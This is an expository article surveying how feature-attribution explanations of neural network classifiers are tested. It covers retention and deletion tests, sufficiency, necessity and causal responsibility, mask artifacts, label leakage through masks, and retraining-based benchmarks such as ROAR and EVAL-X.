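# Completeness and soundness as tests of feature-attribution explanations of neural networks

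## How is a heat map tested by hiding parts of the input?

A feature-attribution explanation scores each part of an input by its importance to a neural network's output. The parts are usually pixels in a photograph, and words or word fragments (tokens) in a text. Completeness and soundness, terms from logic, are standards for judging such explanations. They extend an older check in which a researcher hides part of the input and runs the network again.

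Most of the networks in question are classifiers. A classifier takes an input x and computes a raw number, called a logit, for each possible label. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability that the network f assigns to the label a on the input x is written f(x, a). For one photograph in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues, 2022), f(x, desk) is about 0.67, f(x, desktop computer) is about 0.13, and all other labels together account for the rest.

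An attribution method takes a network, an input and a label and returns a heat map, which gives each feature an importance score and is often drawn as colours over the image. The same image can have a different heat map for each label. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, examined a photograph of several sheep in which a standard image classifier, ResNet50, also detected a cow. Their heat maps highlighted a white animal for "sheep" and a black one for "cow". They suspected that the training data contained few black sheep.

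*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys attribution methods, which fall into a few families. Gradient-based methods take the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel, so a pixel scores high if the output is sensitive to tiny changes in it. Shapley-based methods, which go back to a 1953 formula for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game, add the features one at a time in every possible order and credit each with the average change in output when it is added. Mask-optimising methods search for a mask, a choice of which features to keep and which to hide, that preserves the output with very few pixels or ruins it by hiding very few. RISE is related to this last family. It averages thousands of random masks, giving more weight to those under which the output stayed high.

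These methods often contradict one another. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six of them in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. There is no correct heat map to check them against, so researchers test for faithfulness, the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour on a particular input (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, 2026). In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst combination, and imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a persuasive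 explanation that is wrong about how the model arrived at it.

### Keeping pixels and deleting them

The usual test of faithfulness is the retention test, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced under the name of insertion. For an image with d pixels and a heat map for the label a, it runs as follows:

1. Rank the pixels from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Keep the top k pixels and hide the rest.
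3. Fill the hidden positions with something uninformative, such as gray or a blurred copy of the image. This filling is the infill.
4. Run the unchanged network on the composite image and record the probability of a.
5. Repeat for larger and larger k until the whole image is back.

Plotted against the share of pixels kept, the recorded probabilities form a curve, and the area under that curve is the score. If x_k stands for the image with only its top k pixels intact, the area is simply an average:

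area under the insertion curve = (1/d) × [f(x_1, a) + f(x_2, a) + … + f(x_d, a)]

A large area means that a few top-ranked pixels were enough to restore the probability. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so researchers add pixels in blocks or sample values of k at random.

The deletion test starts from the intact image, hides the top k pixels, and records how fast the probability of a falls as k increases. In this test, a small area under the resulting curve is good.

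Suppose a network gives "goldfish" a probability of 0.90 on an image made up of five patches and 0.05 on an entirely gray image. A heat map ranks the five patches C, A, E, B, D.

| k | Retention: top k kept | Deletion: top k hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The retention score is the average of the middle column, 0.77, and the deletion score is the average of the right-hand column, 0.20. For a heat map with the opposite ranking, the retention test would keep D first, then D and B, and so on. With the same gray infill, the probabilities would be 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.90, an average of only 0.37.

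Published scores for different methods can be close. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Petsiuk and colleagues measured a retention score of 0.727 for RISE on ResNet50. Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, scored 0.677, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input, scored 0.694. The deletion scores were 0.108 for RISE, 0.123 for Grad-CAM and 0.122 for LIME. All three methods find pixels that matter to the output, and their scores on each test differ by 0.05 or less.

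Differences of that size make the infill important. For retention, Petsiuk and colleagues started from a blurred image, because the sharp edges of a patch on a flat background can themselves act as evidence for the classifier. They noted that blurring gave every method a higher score. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can make up for the detail lost in a small blurred region by using the surroundings. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel still follow this pairing as the standard in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026). Gupta and colleagues use gray for retention, and *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages each score over black, mean-coloured and blurred infills. Scores from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, even when they have the same name.

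The size of each deletion step also affects what the test can show. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) deals with images so large that the decisive evidence can occupy less than 0.01% of the area. An ordinary deletion test removes all of this evidence in the first step, so its curve cannot show whether the heat map ranked the evidence first. The paper therefore adds a curve on a logarithmic scale.

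The retention score and the deletion score, as Petsiuk and colleagues define deletion, do not determine each other. Their deletion test removes the highest-ranked pixels first, so it feeds the network different composite images from those in the retention test. Møller and colleagues derive an identity under which, given the same infill, the area for one test equals 1 minus the area for the other, but their formula for deletion removes the lowest-ranked pixels first.

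For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven language datasets, proposed the counterparts that most later work has adopted. Let s(x) be the probability of the label that the model predicts on the full text. Then

sufficiency = s(x) − s(kept words only)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(kept words removed)

Sufficiency corresponds to the retention test and comprehensiveness to the deletion test. Both measure a drop in the model's output, so a good heat map has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness. In the goldfish example, the top two patches have a sufficiency of 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 and a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. To avoid depending on a single cut-off, DeYoung and colleagues average each score over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens.

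They also scored random rankings as a baseline. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.212, against 0.034 for random rankings, and a sufficiency of 0.014, against 0.122. On MultiRC, another dataset, LIME's sufficiency was −0.079, meaning the model was on average more confident with part of the text than with all of it. Both measures remain common for today's language models, according to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026).

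The two measures can also conflict. Shanklin and colleagues prove that sufficiency can favour one explanation of an output while comprehensiveness favours a rival explanation. In their view, faithfulness is not fully defined, and each test completes the definition differently.

### Tests that need people or a new network

Retention and deletion tests require only the trained network, some data and the heat map. Gupta and colleagues call such tests intrinsic. Other tests use human labels or train further networks, and they measure different things.

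The pointing game, a typical test with human labels, counts a hit when the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues used it but warned against relying too heavily on the results. If a network recognises cars by the road beneath them, a heat map that correctly highlights the road counts as a miss. Jacovi and Goldberg would keep human judgement out of faithfulness tests entirely, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. DeYoung and colleagues found that agreement with human labels and faithfulness can favour different methods. On film reviews, a model's attention weights (the internal weights with which it combines words) agreed more closely than LIME's scores with the passages annotators had marked (0.417 against 0.280), but LIME scored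 higher on comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129).

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) pointed out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that an image with altered pixels may look like nothing in the training data, and that the output may fall for that reason alone. ROAR ("remove and retrain") addresses this problem by hiding the top-scored pixels throughout the dataset, training a new network on the result, and checking whether accuracy drops further than it does after random hiding. Sarpong and Commey consider it computationally demanding but one of the more defensible criteria. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) object in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* that the new network can learn to rely on pixels that the original did not use. ROAR would then measure where the data hold information rather than how the original network used it. This objection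 seems decisive if the goal is to explain one particular trained network.

### Complete and sound

In logic, a proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement, and sound if it can prove no false one. Neither property guarantees the other. A system that proves every statement is complete but useless, because it also proves the false ones, and a system that proves nothing is still sound.

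Gupta and colleagues apply completeness and soundness to heat maps. The statement to be proved is that the network assigns label a to input x, the heat map is the proof, and the retention test checks that proof. A good retention score for the predicted label is evidence of completeness. Soundness depends on whether the same attribution method could score as well for a label that the network rejects, which this score does not show.

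Researchers disagree on what "completeness" and "soundness" mean for explanations, so each sense needs a qualifier. In the proof-style sense, used by Gupta and colleagues, completeness means that heat maps can justify the labels to which the network gives high probability, and soundness means that they cannot justify the others. In the set-based sense, completeness means that the highlighted features include all the predictive ones, and soundness means that they include only predictive ones. In the game-based sense, completeness means that a helpful selector of features can convince a classifier of the right class, and soundness means that an adversarial selector cannot convince it of a wrong one. Shanklin and colleagues point out that some authors also use "completeness" as a synonym for faithfulness.

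The completeness axiom is something else again. It requires the scores in a heat map to add up to the difference between the output on the input x and the output on a baseline x′, such as a black image:

a_1 + a_2 + … + a_n = F(x) − F(x′)

Here F is the output being explained and a_i is the score of feature i. Sundararajan and colleagues designed a method called Integrated Gradients that satisfies the axiom. For each feature, it averages the derivative of F with respect to that feature along the straight line from x′ to x, then multiplies the average by the feature's total change. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the resulting scores sum to the change in F.

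Sarpong and Commey illustrate the benefit of Integrated Gradients over a plain gradient with a function of one feature, F(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), at x = 1 with baseline 0. The output rises by 0.993 between the baseline and x = 1, but the curve is nearly flat at x = 1. The derivative there is only 0.034, so a plain gradient makes the feature look irrelevant. Integrated Gradients attributes the full 0.993 to the feature.

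With more than one feature, the axiom fixes the total of the scores but does little to constrain how that total is divided among the features. Another example from Sarpong and Commey is F = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½. From the baseline (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1. Both answers satisfy the axiom. Haddad, Barkan and colleagues observe in *Soft Local Completeness* that even a flat heat map, with the same score for every pixel, can satisfy it once someone rescales the scores to the right total. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of the pixels, so it doesn't change the results of the retention and deletion tests.

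## If the kept features suffice, did the network use them?

A good retention score does not show which features the network relied on when it had the whole input, which is what people who look at a heat map usually want to know. A set of features is sufficient if the output stays the same when only that set is visible. It is necessary if the output changes when that set alone is hidden. The network used a feature if the feature played a part in producing the output on this particular input. The retention test checks sufficiency and the deletion test checks necessity, both for one choice of infill, but neither checks whether the network used the features.

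### A model with three features

Suppose a model takes three features, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if x₁ or x₂ is 1, and it ignores x₃. The input is (1, 1, 1), so the output is 1. We hide a feature by setting it to 0.

| Set | Retention: output with only this set kept | Deletion: output with this set hidden |
|---|---|---|
| {x₁} | 1 | 1 |
| {x₃} | 0 | 1 |
| {x₁, x₃} | 1 | 1 |
| {x₁, x₂} | 1 | 0 |

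The set {x₁, x₃} passes the retention test although the model ignores x₃, because x₁ alone keeps the output at 1. The set {x₁} also passes, but a heat map that highlights only x₁ doesn't show that x₂ could have produced the same output.

The deletion test rejects {x₁, x₃}, but it also rejects {x₁}, because x₂ keeps the output at 1 when x₁ is deleted. Deleting one feature at a time makes x₁ look as irrelevant as x₃. The output falls only when x₁ and x₂ are both deleted.

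If the model instead outputs 1 only when both x₁ and x₂ are 1, it outputs 0 whether {x₁} is kept alone or hidden, so {x₁} fails retention and passes deletion. {x₁, x₃} also passes deletion, although the model again doesn't use x₃. Keeping {x₁, x₂} gives 1 and hiding it gives 0, the same results as before, even though the earlier model needed only one of the two features and this one needs both.

A retention test therefore cannot detect unused features kept alongside sufficient ones, or other sufficient sets elsewhere in the input. A deletion test can reveal that another sufficient set exists, because the output stays high after deletion, but it does not show where that set is. Neither test rules out unused features, since the full set {x₁, x₂, x₃} passes both tests in both models. Dropping features from the set one at a time, and leaving out any that make no difference, would eliminate x₃,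 but the standard tests don't include this step.

### What it could mean to use a feature

In the model that needs either feature, changing x₁ alone or x₂ alone would not change the output, yet it would be odd to conclude that the model used neither. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) uses a definition of "actual cause" by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl that handles such cases. For a classifier whose features can vary independently, a set of features caused the output under this definition if changing their values would change the output and changing only some of them would not. Each feature in such a set counts as a cause.

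Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, also use a graded version. A feature's degree of responsibility is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest cause that contains it. In the either-feature model the smallest cause is {x₁, x₂}, so x₁ and x₂ each have responsibility ½. In the model that needs both, each is a cause by itself and has responsibility 1. In both models x₃ belongs to no cause and has responsibility 0. Responsibility therefore distinguishes the two models, which the retention and deletion results for {x₁, x₂} did not do. Computing responsibility exactly is intractable for images, so practical tools approximate it.

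Responsibility still depends only on inputs and outputs. Consider two programs for the either-feature model. The first adds x₁ and x₂ and outputs 1 if the sum is at least 1. The second reads x₁ and outputs 1 if x₁ is 1; otherwise it reads x₂ and outputs its value. On the input (1, 1, 1), the second program never reads x₂. But the two programs agree on every input, so no test that hides features and records outputs can tell them apart. If "used" refers to what the network computed on a particular input, finding out requires looking inside the network or building it so that the answer is known beforehand.

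Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, take the latter course with language models and explanations in words. They edit a model's knowledge so that two versions give the same answer for different reasons. One question asks for the country that completes the analogy "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to". The answer France follows from Paris being the capital, and also from the looser fact that Paris is a city in France. In one version they change France's capital to another city, which leaves only the looser fact, so both versions should still answer France. Zaman and Srivastava count the explanation about cities as faithful to both versions, so they can compare the two explanations only on the altered version, where the one about capitals is wrong. For the unaltered version, their design guarantees that the city relation would have been enough,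 but not that the model used it.

### Several sufficient sets in one input

Trained networks have the same kind of redundancy as the either-feature model. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, devised a way to find it. They define a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of features that keeps the output at or above a chosen threshold while all other features are hidden, usually behind their average values. An exhaustive search is out of the question, so they work backwards:

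1. Start with everything visible. Hide the feature whose loss lowers the output least, and repeat until nothing is left.
2. Restore features in the reverse order, beginning with the last one hidden, until the output reaches the threshold. The restored features form one subset.
3. Hide that subset permanently and repeat the procedure on the remaining features, stopping when they cannot reach the threshold even together.

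The procedure returns two subsets, {x₁} and {x₂}, for the either-feature model, and the single subset {x₁, x₂} for the model that needs both features. It never returns x₃, because removing a feature that the model ignores never changes the output.

The procedure hides every pixel before it starts restoring any, because stopping when the probability first falls below the threshold could miss a smaller set of pixels that also reaches it. For one handwritten 9, the probability of "9" fell below the threshold of 0.7 as the procedure hid pixels, then rose above it again with fewer pixels left.

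Carter and colleagues applied the procedure to a network that predicts ratings from beer reviews. In one review, it found three separate groups of words, each sufficient on its own for a positive aroma prediction. They also compared their subsets with the top-ranked words from LIME and Integrated Gradients. With the same number of words, those selections often failed to preserve the prediction. When they added words until the selections preserved it, the selections became much longer and included many more unimportant words. Sets that pass a retention test can therefore include features that contribute little, although a word may also look unimportant when removed alone because it has a duplicate elsewhere in the review.

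The subsets cannot overlap, which keeps the search manageable but can make it miss features responsible for the output. Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least two of its three features are 1, and the input is again (1, 1, 1). The procedure returns one pair, say {x₁, x₂}, and stops, because x₃ alone cannot produce the output. The pair passes retention because it is sufficient, and deletion because hiding it changes the output to 0. But x₃ plays the same role as x₁ and x₂ and has the same responsibility, ½. The example contradicts Carter and colleagues' claim that the values responsible for a decision must lie within the collection of subsets.

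Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, offer a way to measure how much a list of sufficient sets leaves out. They consider many variations of the input and compute two probabilities for a condition c, such as "x₁ is 1":

sufficiency of c = P(the output occurs, given c)

necessity of c = P(c, given that the output occurs)

Suppose all eight combinations of feature values are equally likely. In the either-feature model, the output is 1 in six of them. The output is 1 whenever x₁ is 1, so the sufficiency of x₁ is 1. But x₁ is 1 in only four of the six cases, so its necessity is ⅔, and an explanation that names only x₁ misses a third of the cases where the output is 1. The condition "x₁ or x₂ is 1" covers all six, so its necessity is 1. In the model that needs both features, the sufficiency of x₁ drops to ½ and its necessity rises to 1.

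Researchers have used a coarse grid to count the alternative sets of sufficient features in photographs. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) divided 5,000 ImageNet images into a 7 by 7 grid and searched for minimal sets of patches on which the network kept at least 90% of its original confidence. About 80% of the images had such a set covering no more than a fifth of the picture. About 30% had more than one, if two sets could share a single patch. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) used the same grid on 50,000 images because, according to the paper, Grad-CAM works at that resolution. A finer grid could reveal more alternatives.

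Some of these alternatives are disturbing because they don't contain the labeled object. In a photograph of a tennis player that a ResNet50 labels "racket", Chockler and colleagues found three small regions that each sufficed for the label. Two contain part of the racket, and the network gives them a confidence of about 0.23. The third shows only part of the player's shorts, and the confidence is 0.25. A heat map confined to the racket would pass a retention test but not show this association. However, the shorts may have contributed little while the racket was in view. Hiding only the racket would test that more directly.

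### Confident answers from scattered pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, went much further in testing sufficiency. They used backward selection to find the pixels that best preserved a network's prediction, then set the rest to zero. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, they kept 5% of each image, or about 50 pixels. On ImageNet they kept 10%, using a faster, gradient-based search that removes pixels in batches. They also trained new networks on only the selected pixels, and ran both experiments with randomly chosen pixels for comparison.

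| Accuracy (%) | ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, 5% of pixels | Inception v3 on ImageNet, 10% of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, full images | 95.2 | 77.2 |
| Original network, selected pixels | 94.8 | 73.9 |
| Original network, random pixels | 10.1 | 0.8 |
| New network trained and tested on selected pixels | 95.0 | 71.4 |
| New network trained and tested on random pixels | 51.3 | 64.5 |

The original CIFAR-10 networks were on average slightly more confident on the selected pixels than on the full images. Four people who classified 100 of the reduced images got 19.2% right, compared with 10% expected from guessing. They got 68.2% right when half of the pixels were visible. On ImageNet, the sufficient pixels often lay outside the object, such as on the plate and table around a pizza, or in the sky for a traffic light. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that a network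 finds strong evidence for a class in regions with no meaningful features. They attribute it to statistical patterns in the datasets, which networks learn because the patterns predict the labels.

Part of this is clearly a fault in the networks. A classifier that is 99% confident about 50 scattered pixels has no sensible way of detecting that most of its evidence is missing. Carter and colleagues also found that misclassified images had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones, even though the networks were less confident about the misclassified images and lower confidence would normally mean that more pixels were needed. This links subset size to mistakes on ordinary images.

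Several of Carter and colleagues' other results suggest that their findings may come from the test itself. One ResNet18 classified images with 94.8% accuracy from its own selected pixels, but a second ResNet18, trained the same way from a different random start, reached only 25.8% on the same pixels. Carter and colleagues infer that different networks rely on different patterns. It is equally possible that the search found pixels that keep one network's output high when everything else is zero, a kind of image the network was never trained on.

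Carter and colleagues base their argument that the patterns are real on new networks trained only on the selected pixels. On CIFAR-10, these networks classified the selected pixels about as accurately as ordinary networks classify full images. But a ResNet20 reaches 92.5% when trained on full images and 94.9% when trained on the 5% of pixels that a ResNet18 selected. Those pixels are unlikely to hold more natural evidence than the whole image. More likely, the selection reveals the ResNet18's own prediction, since the positions of the kept pixels can carry information. New ResNet18s trained on selected pixels also scored only 20.9% on full images. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that full images differ from what these networks were trained on, and that the networks may not use the same features as the originals.

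The location of the pixels is also weak evidence of what the network used. For ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, the subsets clustered along the bottom edge because of how the search broke ties. With random tie-breaking, they moved towards the centre. On ImageNet, Carter and colleagues read a concentration near the borders as a sign that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. But the gradient-based search they used there also produced edge-heavy subsets on CIFAR-10, where the original search did not. Both searches return sufficient subsets, but when an image has many of them, which one is returned depends partly on the search.

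Carter and colleagues tried two remedies: averaging several networks, and hiding a random fifth of the pixels during training and testing. Both enlarged the subsets. Hiding pixels also raised ResNet18's accuracy on corrupted images from 75.1% to 80.4%. That gain is a real improvement in the model, but the larger subsets are harder to interpret, because a network trained with hidden pixels is also better prepared for the sufficiency test, which hides pixels too.

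The experiments show that tiny, meaningless sets of pixels can be sufficient for these networks, but not that a network given the full photograph of a pizza gave its answer because of the table.

### Requiring sufficiency and necessity together

An obvious response is to demand sets that pass both tests. Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2024), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, turn this into a single score. They write f_S(x) for the average output when the features in S keep their values and the others are drawn at random from a reference distribution. With everything drawn at random, the average output is the baseline f_∅(x). For a set S whose complement is R:

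sufficiency gap = |f(x) − f_S(x)|

necessity gap = |f_R(x) − f_∅(x)|

combined gap = α × sufficiency gap + (1 − α) × necessity gap

The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and the aim is to find the set S with the smallest combined gap within a size limit. Necessity is stricter here than in an ordinary deletion test because hiding S must return the output all the way to the baseline.

In the either-feature model with α = ½ and zeros as the infill, {x₃} has a combined gap of 1, {x₁} and {x₁, x₃} have 0.5, and {x₁, x₂} has 0. With a limit of two features, minimizing the combined gap selects the right pair. With a limit of three, the full set also has a gap of 0, so the explanation can again include the unused x₃ unless the method favors smaller sets. In the majority model, {x₁, x₂} has a gap of 0 even though it leaves out x₃.

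Bharti and colleagues tested a network that detects bleeding in brain scans. In the scans they display, the sufficient sets covered one or two of the haemorrhages but never all, while the necessary sets contained at least part of every haemorrhage. A doctor who saw only the sufficient set could wrongly conclude that the network had missed the other bleeds. On 20 scans, existing methods such as Integrated Gradients often found small sufficient sets, but none found necessary ones. Calling a set necessary doesn't mean that hiding it would reverse the prediction, though. In one scan, hiding all the haemorrhages lowered the output to about 0.64, the same as for an average image, so the network still rated bleeding as more likely than not.

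Kelly and Chockler search for minimal sets of pixels that are both sufficient and necessary for the network's top label. They call such sets "complete", a sense unrelated to the proof-style, set-based and game-based ones. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) takes up the same idea for medical images. If revealing more pixels could never change a label that was already correct, every necessary set would overlap with every sufficient one, because deleting pixels outside a sufficient set would leave the label unchanged. Real classifiers violate this assumption. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, a small group of pixels suffices for "ladybug", but revealing no more than 20 further pixels of the same photograph changes the label to a kind of newt.

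Sufficiency for the top label can also be a very weak test. A ResNet50 labelled one photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6, and a tiny set of pixels preserved the label with a confidence of only 0.04. Averaged over three networks and three datasets, Kelly and Chockler's ranking of pixels needed about 4% of the image to preserve the label, but about 53% to find a set that was sufficient, necessary and matched the original confidence. The rankings from LIME and Grad-CAM needed 54% and 59% for such a set, so none of the three narrowed the image down very much.

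Even a set that meets both conditions can contain features that the network does not use, depending on how the hidden features are filled in. Bharti and colleagues trained a network to recognise smiles and used a generative model to redraw the hidden parts of each face. The mouth alone was sufficient but not necessary, because when it was hidden, the generative model drew another smile to match the visible dimples and eyes. The necessary set had to include the dimples and eyes too, and Bharti and colleagues conclude that it gives a more complete picture of which features matter. But a network that responded only to the mouth would produce the same result. The dimples and eyes would still be in the necessary set because the generative model can predict the mouth from them.

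## How can the mask itself produce the answer?

A retention test copies some of a photograph's pixels into a new image and fills the rest with gray. This gray region was not in the photograph, and its outline depends on which pixels the heat map ranked low. The network's output may come partly from this outline. If it does, the outline's effect is wrongly attributed to the kept pixels.

Gupta and colleagues found examples in CIFAR-10. Their network classified one photograph as a ship and another as a bird, each with near certainty. They then searched for masks that would make the network classify the ship as a cat and the bird as a frog.

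| Photograph | Label | Probability on the full image | Average in the retention test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | ship | at least 0.99 | about 0.94 |
| Ship | cat | at most 0.00001 | about 0.18 |
| Bird | bird | at least 0.99 | about 0.90 |
| Bird | frog | at most 0.00001 | about 0.71 |

Each average covers every possible number of kept pixels, up to the full image, where the probability of "frog" is practically zero. To average 0.71, the probability must have been above one half for at least two-fifths of that range. The heat map therefore does quite well on the retention test as an explanation of the label "frog", even though the network did not give the picture that label.

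Gupta and colleagues point out that the positions of the gray pixels can themselves carry a signal. Researchers call the resulting shapes mask artifacts. A search for them has many candidates, since an image of 32 by 32 pixels has 2^1024 possible masks. The search that produced the ship and bird masks used a total-variation penalty, which favours smooth masks. This penalty is a common remedy for artifacts, but these masks show that it is only partial.

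The outline may be only part of the cause, because a mask could also remove the evidence for "bird" and keep the pixels that weakly favour "frog". Laying the frog mask over unrelated photographs would help separate the two effects. If the network still classified them as "frog", the outline would be enough by itself to produce that answer.

### A choice of pixels as a code

A mask can also carry the answer as a code, if one program chooses the features and another learns to classify from that choice. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, illustrate this with photographs of boats and islands. Sea and sky appear equally often in both classes, so neither helps to tell them apart. But suppose that a selector looks at the whole photograph and passes on a piece of sea if it contains a boat and a piece of sky if it contains an island.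 A classifier trained on these pieces soon learns that sea means "boat". If half the photographs show boats and all of them contain both sea and sky, then

P(boat | the photograph contains sea) = ½

P(boat | the selector shows sea) = 1

The classifier is always right, but the pieces of sea and sky are worthless as evidence because the selector does the classifying and passes on the result through its choice of piece. One remedy is to add an adversarial selector that tries to exploit this code.

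Such a code can arise without anyone designing it. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studied methods that train a selector and a classifier together, rewarding both when the classifier gets the label right from few features. When one of these methods, L2X, was allowed to show only a single pixel of each image in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the classifier identified 96.0% of the digits. The value of one pixel reveals very little about the digit, but its position can encode the label, since an MNIST image has 784 pixel positions and a code for ten digits needs only ten.

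Jethani and colleagues prove that the training rewards this outcome. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best joint strategy under a penalty on the number of features never selects more than one feature. Selecting nothing can also be a signal, as in another jointly trained system whose selector marked some 1s and 7s by choosing a few pixels or none.

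An ordinary retention test is less exposed to this problem because it uses the original network, which could not have learned the selector's code. Training a new network on masked images removes that protection. The frog mask worked instead because the search had access to the original network and could look for shapes that network already responded to.

### Retraining

The case for training a new network is still strong, because hiding pixels causes a distribution shift, a mismatch between the training and test data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much damage this shift can do by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the mean colour.

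| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Trained and tested on full images | 76.68 |
| Trained on full images, tested with 90% of pixels replaced | 0.5 |
| Trained and tested with 90% of pixels replaced | 63.53 |

The remaining tenth of the pixels held enough information for 63.53% accuracy, so most of the original network's steep drop in accuracy came from the unfamiliarity of the images, not from lost information. The masks were random, so they could not reveal the class and confound this measurement of distribution shift.

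Gupta and colleagues are less worried about the problem, writing that trained networks in practice continue to work on masked images. The two positions are compatible to some extent, because random hiding leaves isolated dots, whereas a good heat map often leaves whole patches intact, and these look more like an ordinary photograph. But the frog mask is a masked image on which a trained network did not work well.

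Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test, to address the shift. They hid 10% to 90% of the pixels, in several steps, and trained five new networks for each combination of method and percentage. The basic gradient methods they tried, including Integrated Gradients, did no better than random rankings at finding informative pixels. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy heat maps, clearly did better than random.

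To show why retraining is necessary, Hooker and colleagues also built a small dataset with 16 features, only four of which carry information about the label. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. The accuracy of the original linear model fell quickly as they removed these 12, while the accuracy of retrained models stayed high until they began to remove the informative four. They conclude that the test without retraining can give a bad ranking a good score.

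Their example also supports the opposite conclusion. All 16 features share a source of noise, so a least-squares model gives weight to the 12 uninformative features, which it uses to estimate the noise and subtract it from the other four. The original model's accuracy fell because it used those 12 features. A retrained model doesn't need them, so ROAR correctly shows that they add little information about the label but doesn't detect their role in the original model.

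Retraining also lets the network learn to read the label from the mask. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine a task in which the label is "left" or "right", depending on where an object lies in the image. A sensible heat map highlights the object, and ROAR then hides it and retrains the network. Each image now has a gray hole where the object was, so the retrained network can tell the label from the hole's position. Its accuracy doesn't fall, so ROAR gives a good heat map a bad score.

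They call this class information leakage and separate it from the information in the remaining pixels with an identity. Let C be the class, M the mask, and x′ the image after hiding and infill. I(x′; C) stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing x′ reduces uncertainty about C. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left-hand side limits the accuracy a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information the remaining pixels add once the mask is known, which is what ROAR is meant to measure. The second is the information in the mask, and the third is the part of it that the altered image does not supply. If the infill is a colour that never occurs in a photograph, the altered image reveals the mask completely, so the third term is zero and all of the mask's information counts towards the result. In the left-or-right task with equally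 common labels, the mask holds one bit, which is the entire label.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, tested how strong the effect can be. They hid 70% of every CIFAR-10 image in two ways. One mask covered a circle in the centre, where the object usually is. The other covered the centre and a small area at the edge, whose position depended on the class. A network retrained with the plain circles reached an accuracy of 0.66 according to the paper's text, or 0.60 according to its chart. A network retrained with the class-dependent areas reached 0.88. The original network, which could not have learned what the areas meant, scored only 0.24 and 0.29. Judged by the retrained networks, as in ROAR, the second mask would seem to remove much less information, although both removed the same central content.

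In a further experiment, Li and colleagues blacked out only 5% of each training image, near the edge and at a position that depended on the class. A network trained on these images classified clean test images with an accuracy of 0.322, compared with 0.887 for a network trained on clean images. The first network had learned the positions of the black areas and largely ignored the objects, although the objects were almost always intact.

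Li and colleagues designed these masks to leak, so the results show how bad the problem can get, not how common it is. Rong and colleagues report significant leakage for popular attribution methods on real data as well. Leakage makes a heat map look worse when a new network trains on what is left after deletion, and better when it trains on the highlighted pixels, as in Carter and colleagues' experiments with 5% of each image.

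### Detecting a code

Jethani and colleagues propose training the new network on random masks instead. Their test, EVAL-X, keeps or hides each feature with equal probability, regardless of what the image contains. Because these masks have no connection to the label, the network can't learn to predict the label from the mask itself. With enough data and training, it learns P(y | x_R), the probability of the label y given only the values of the features in a set R. *Don't be fooled*, a 2023 paper on label leakage, adds that one network trained on random masks can evaluate any method, while ROAR needs new networks for each type of explanation.

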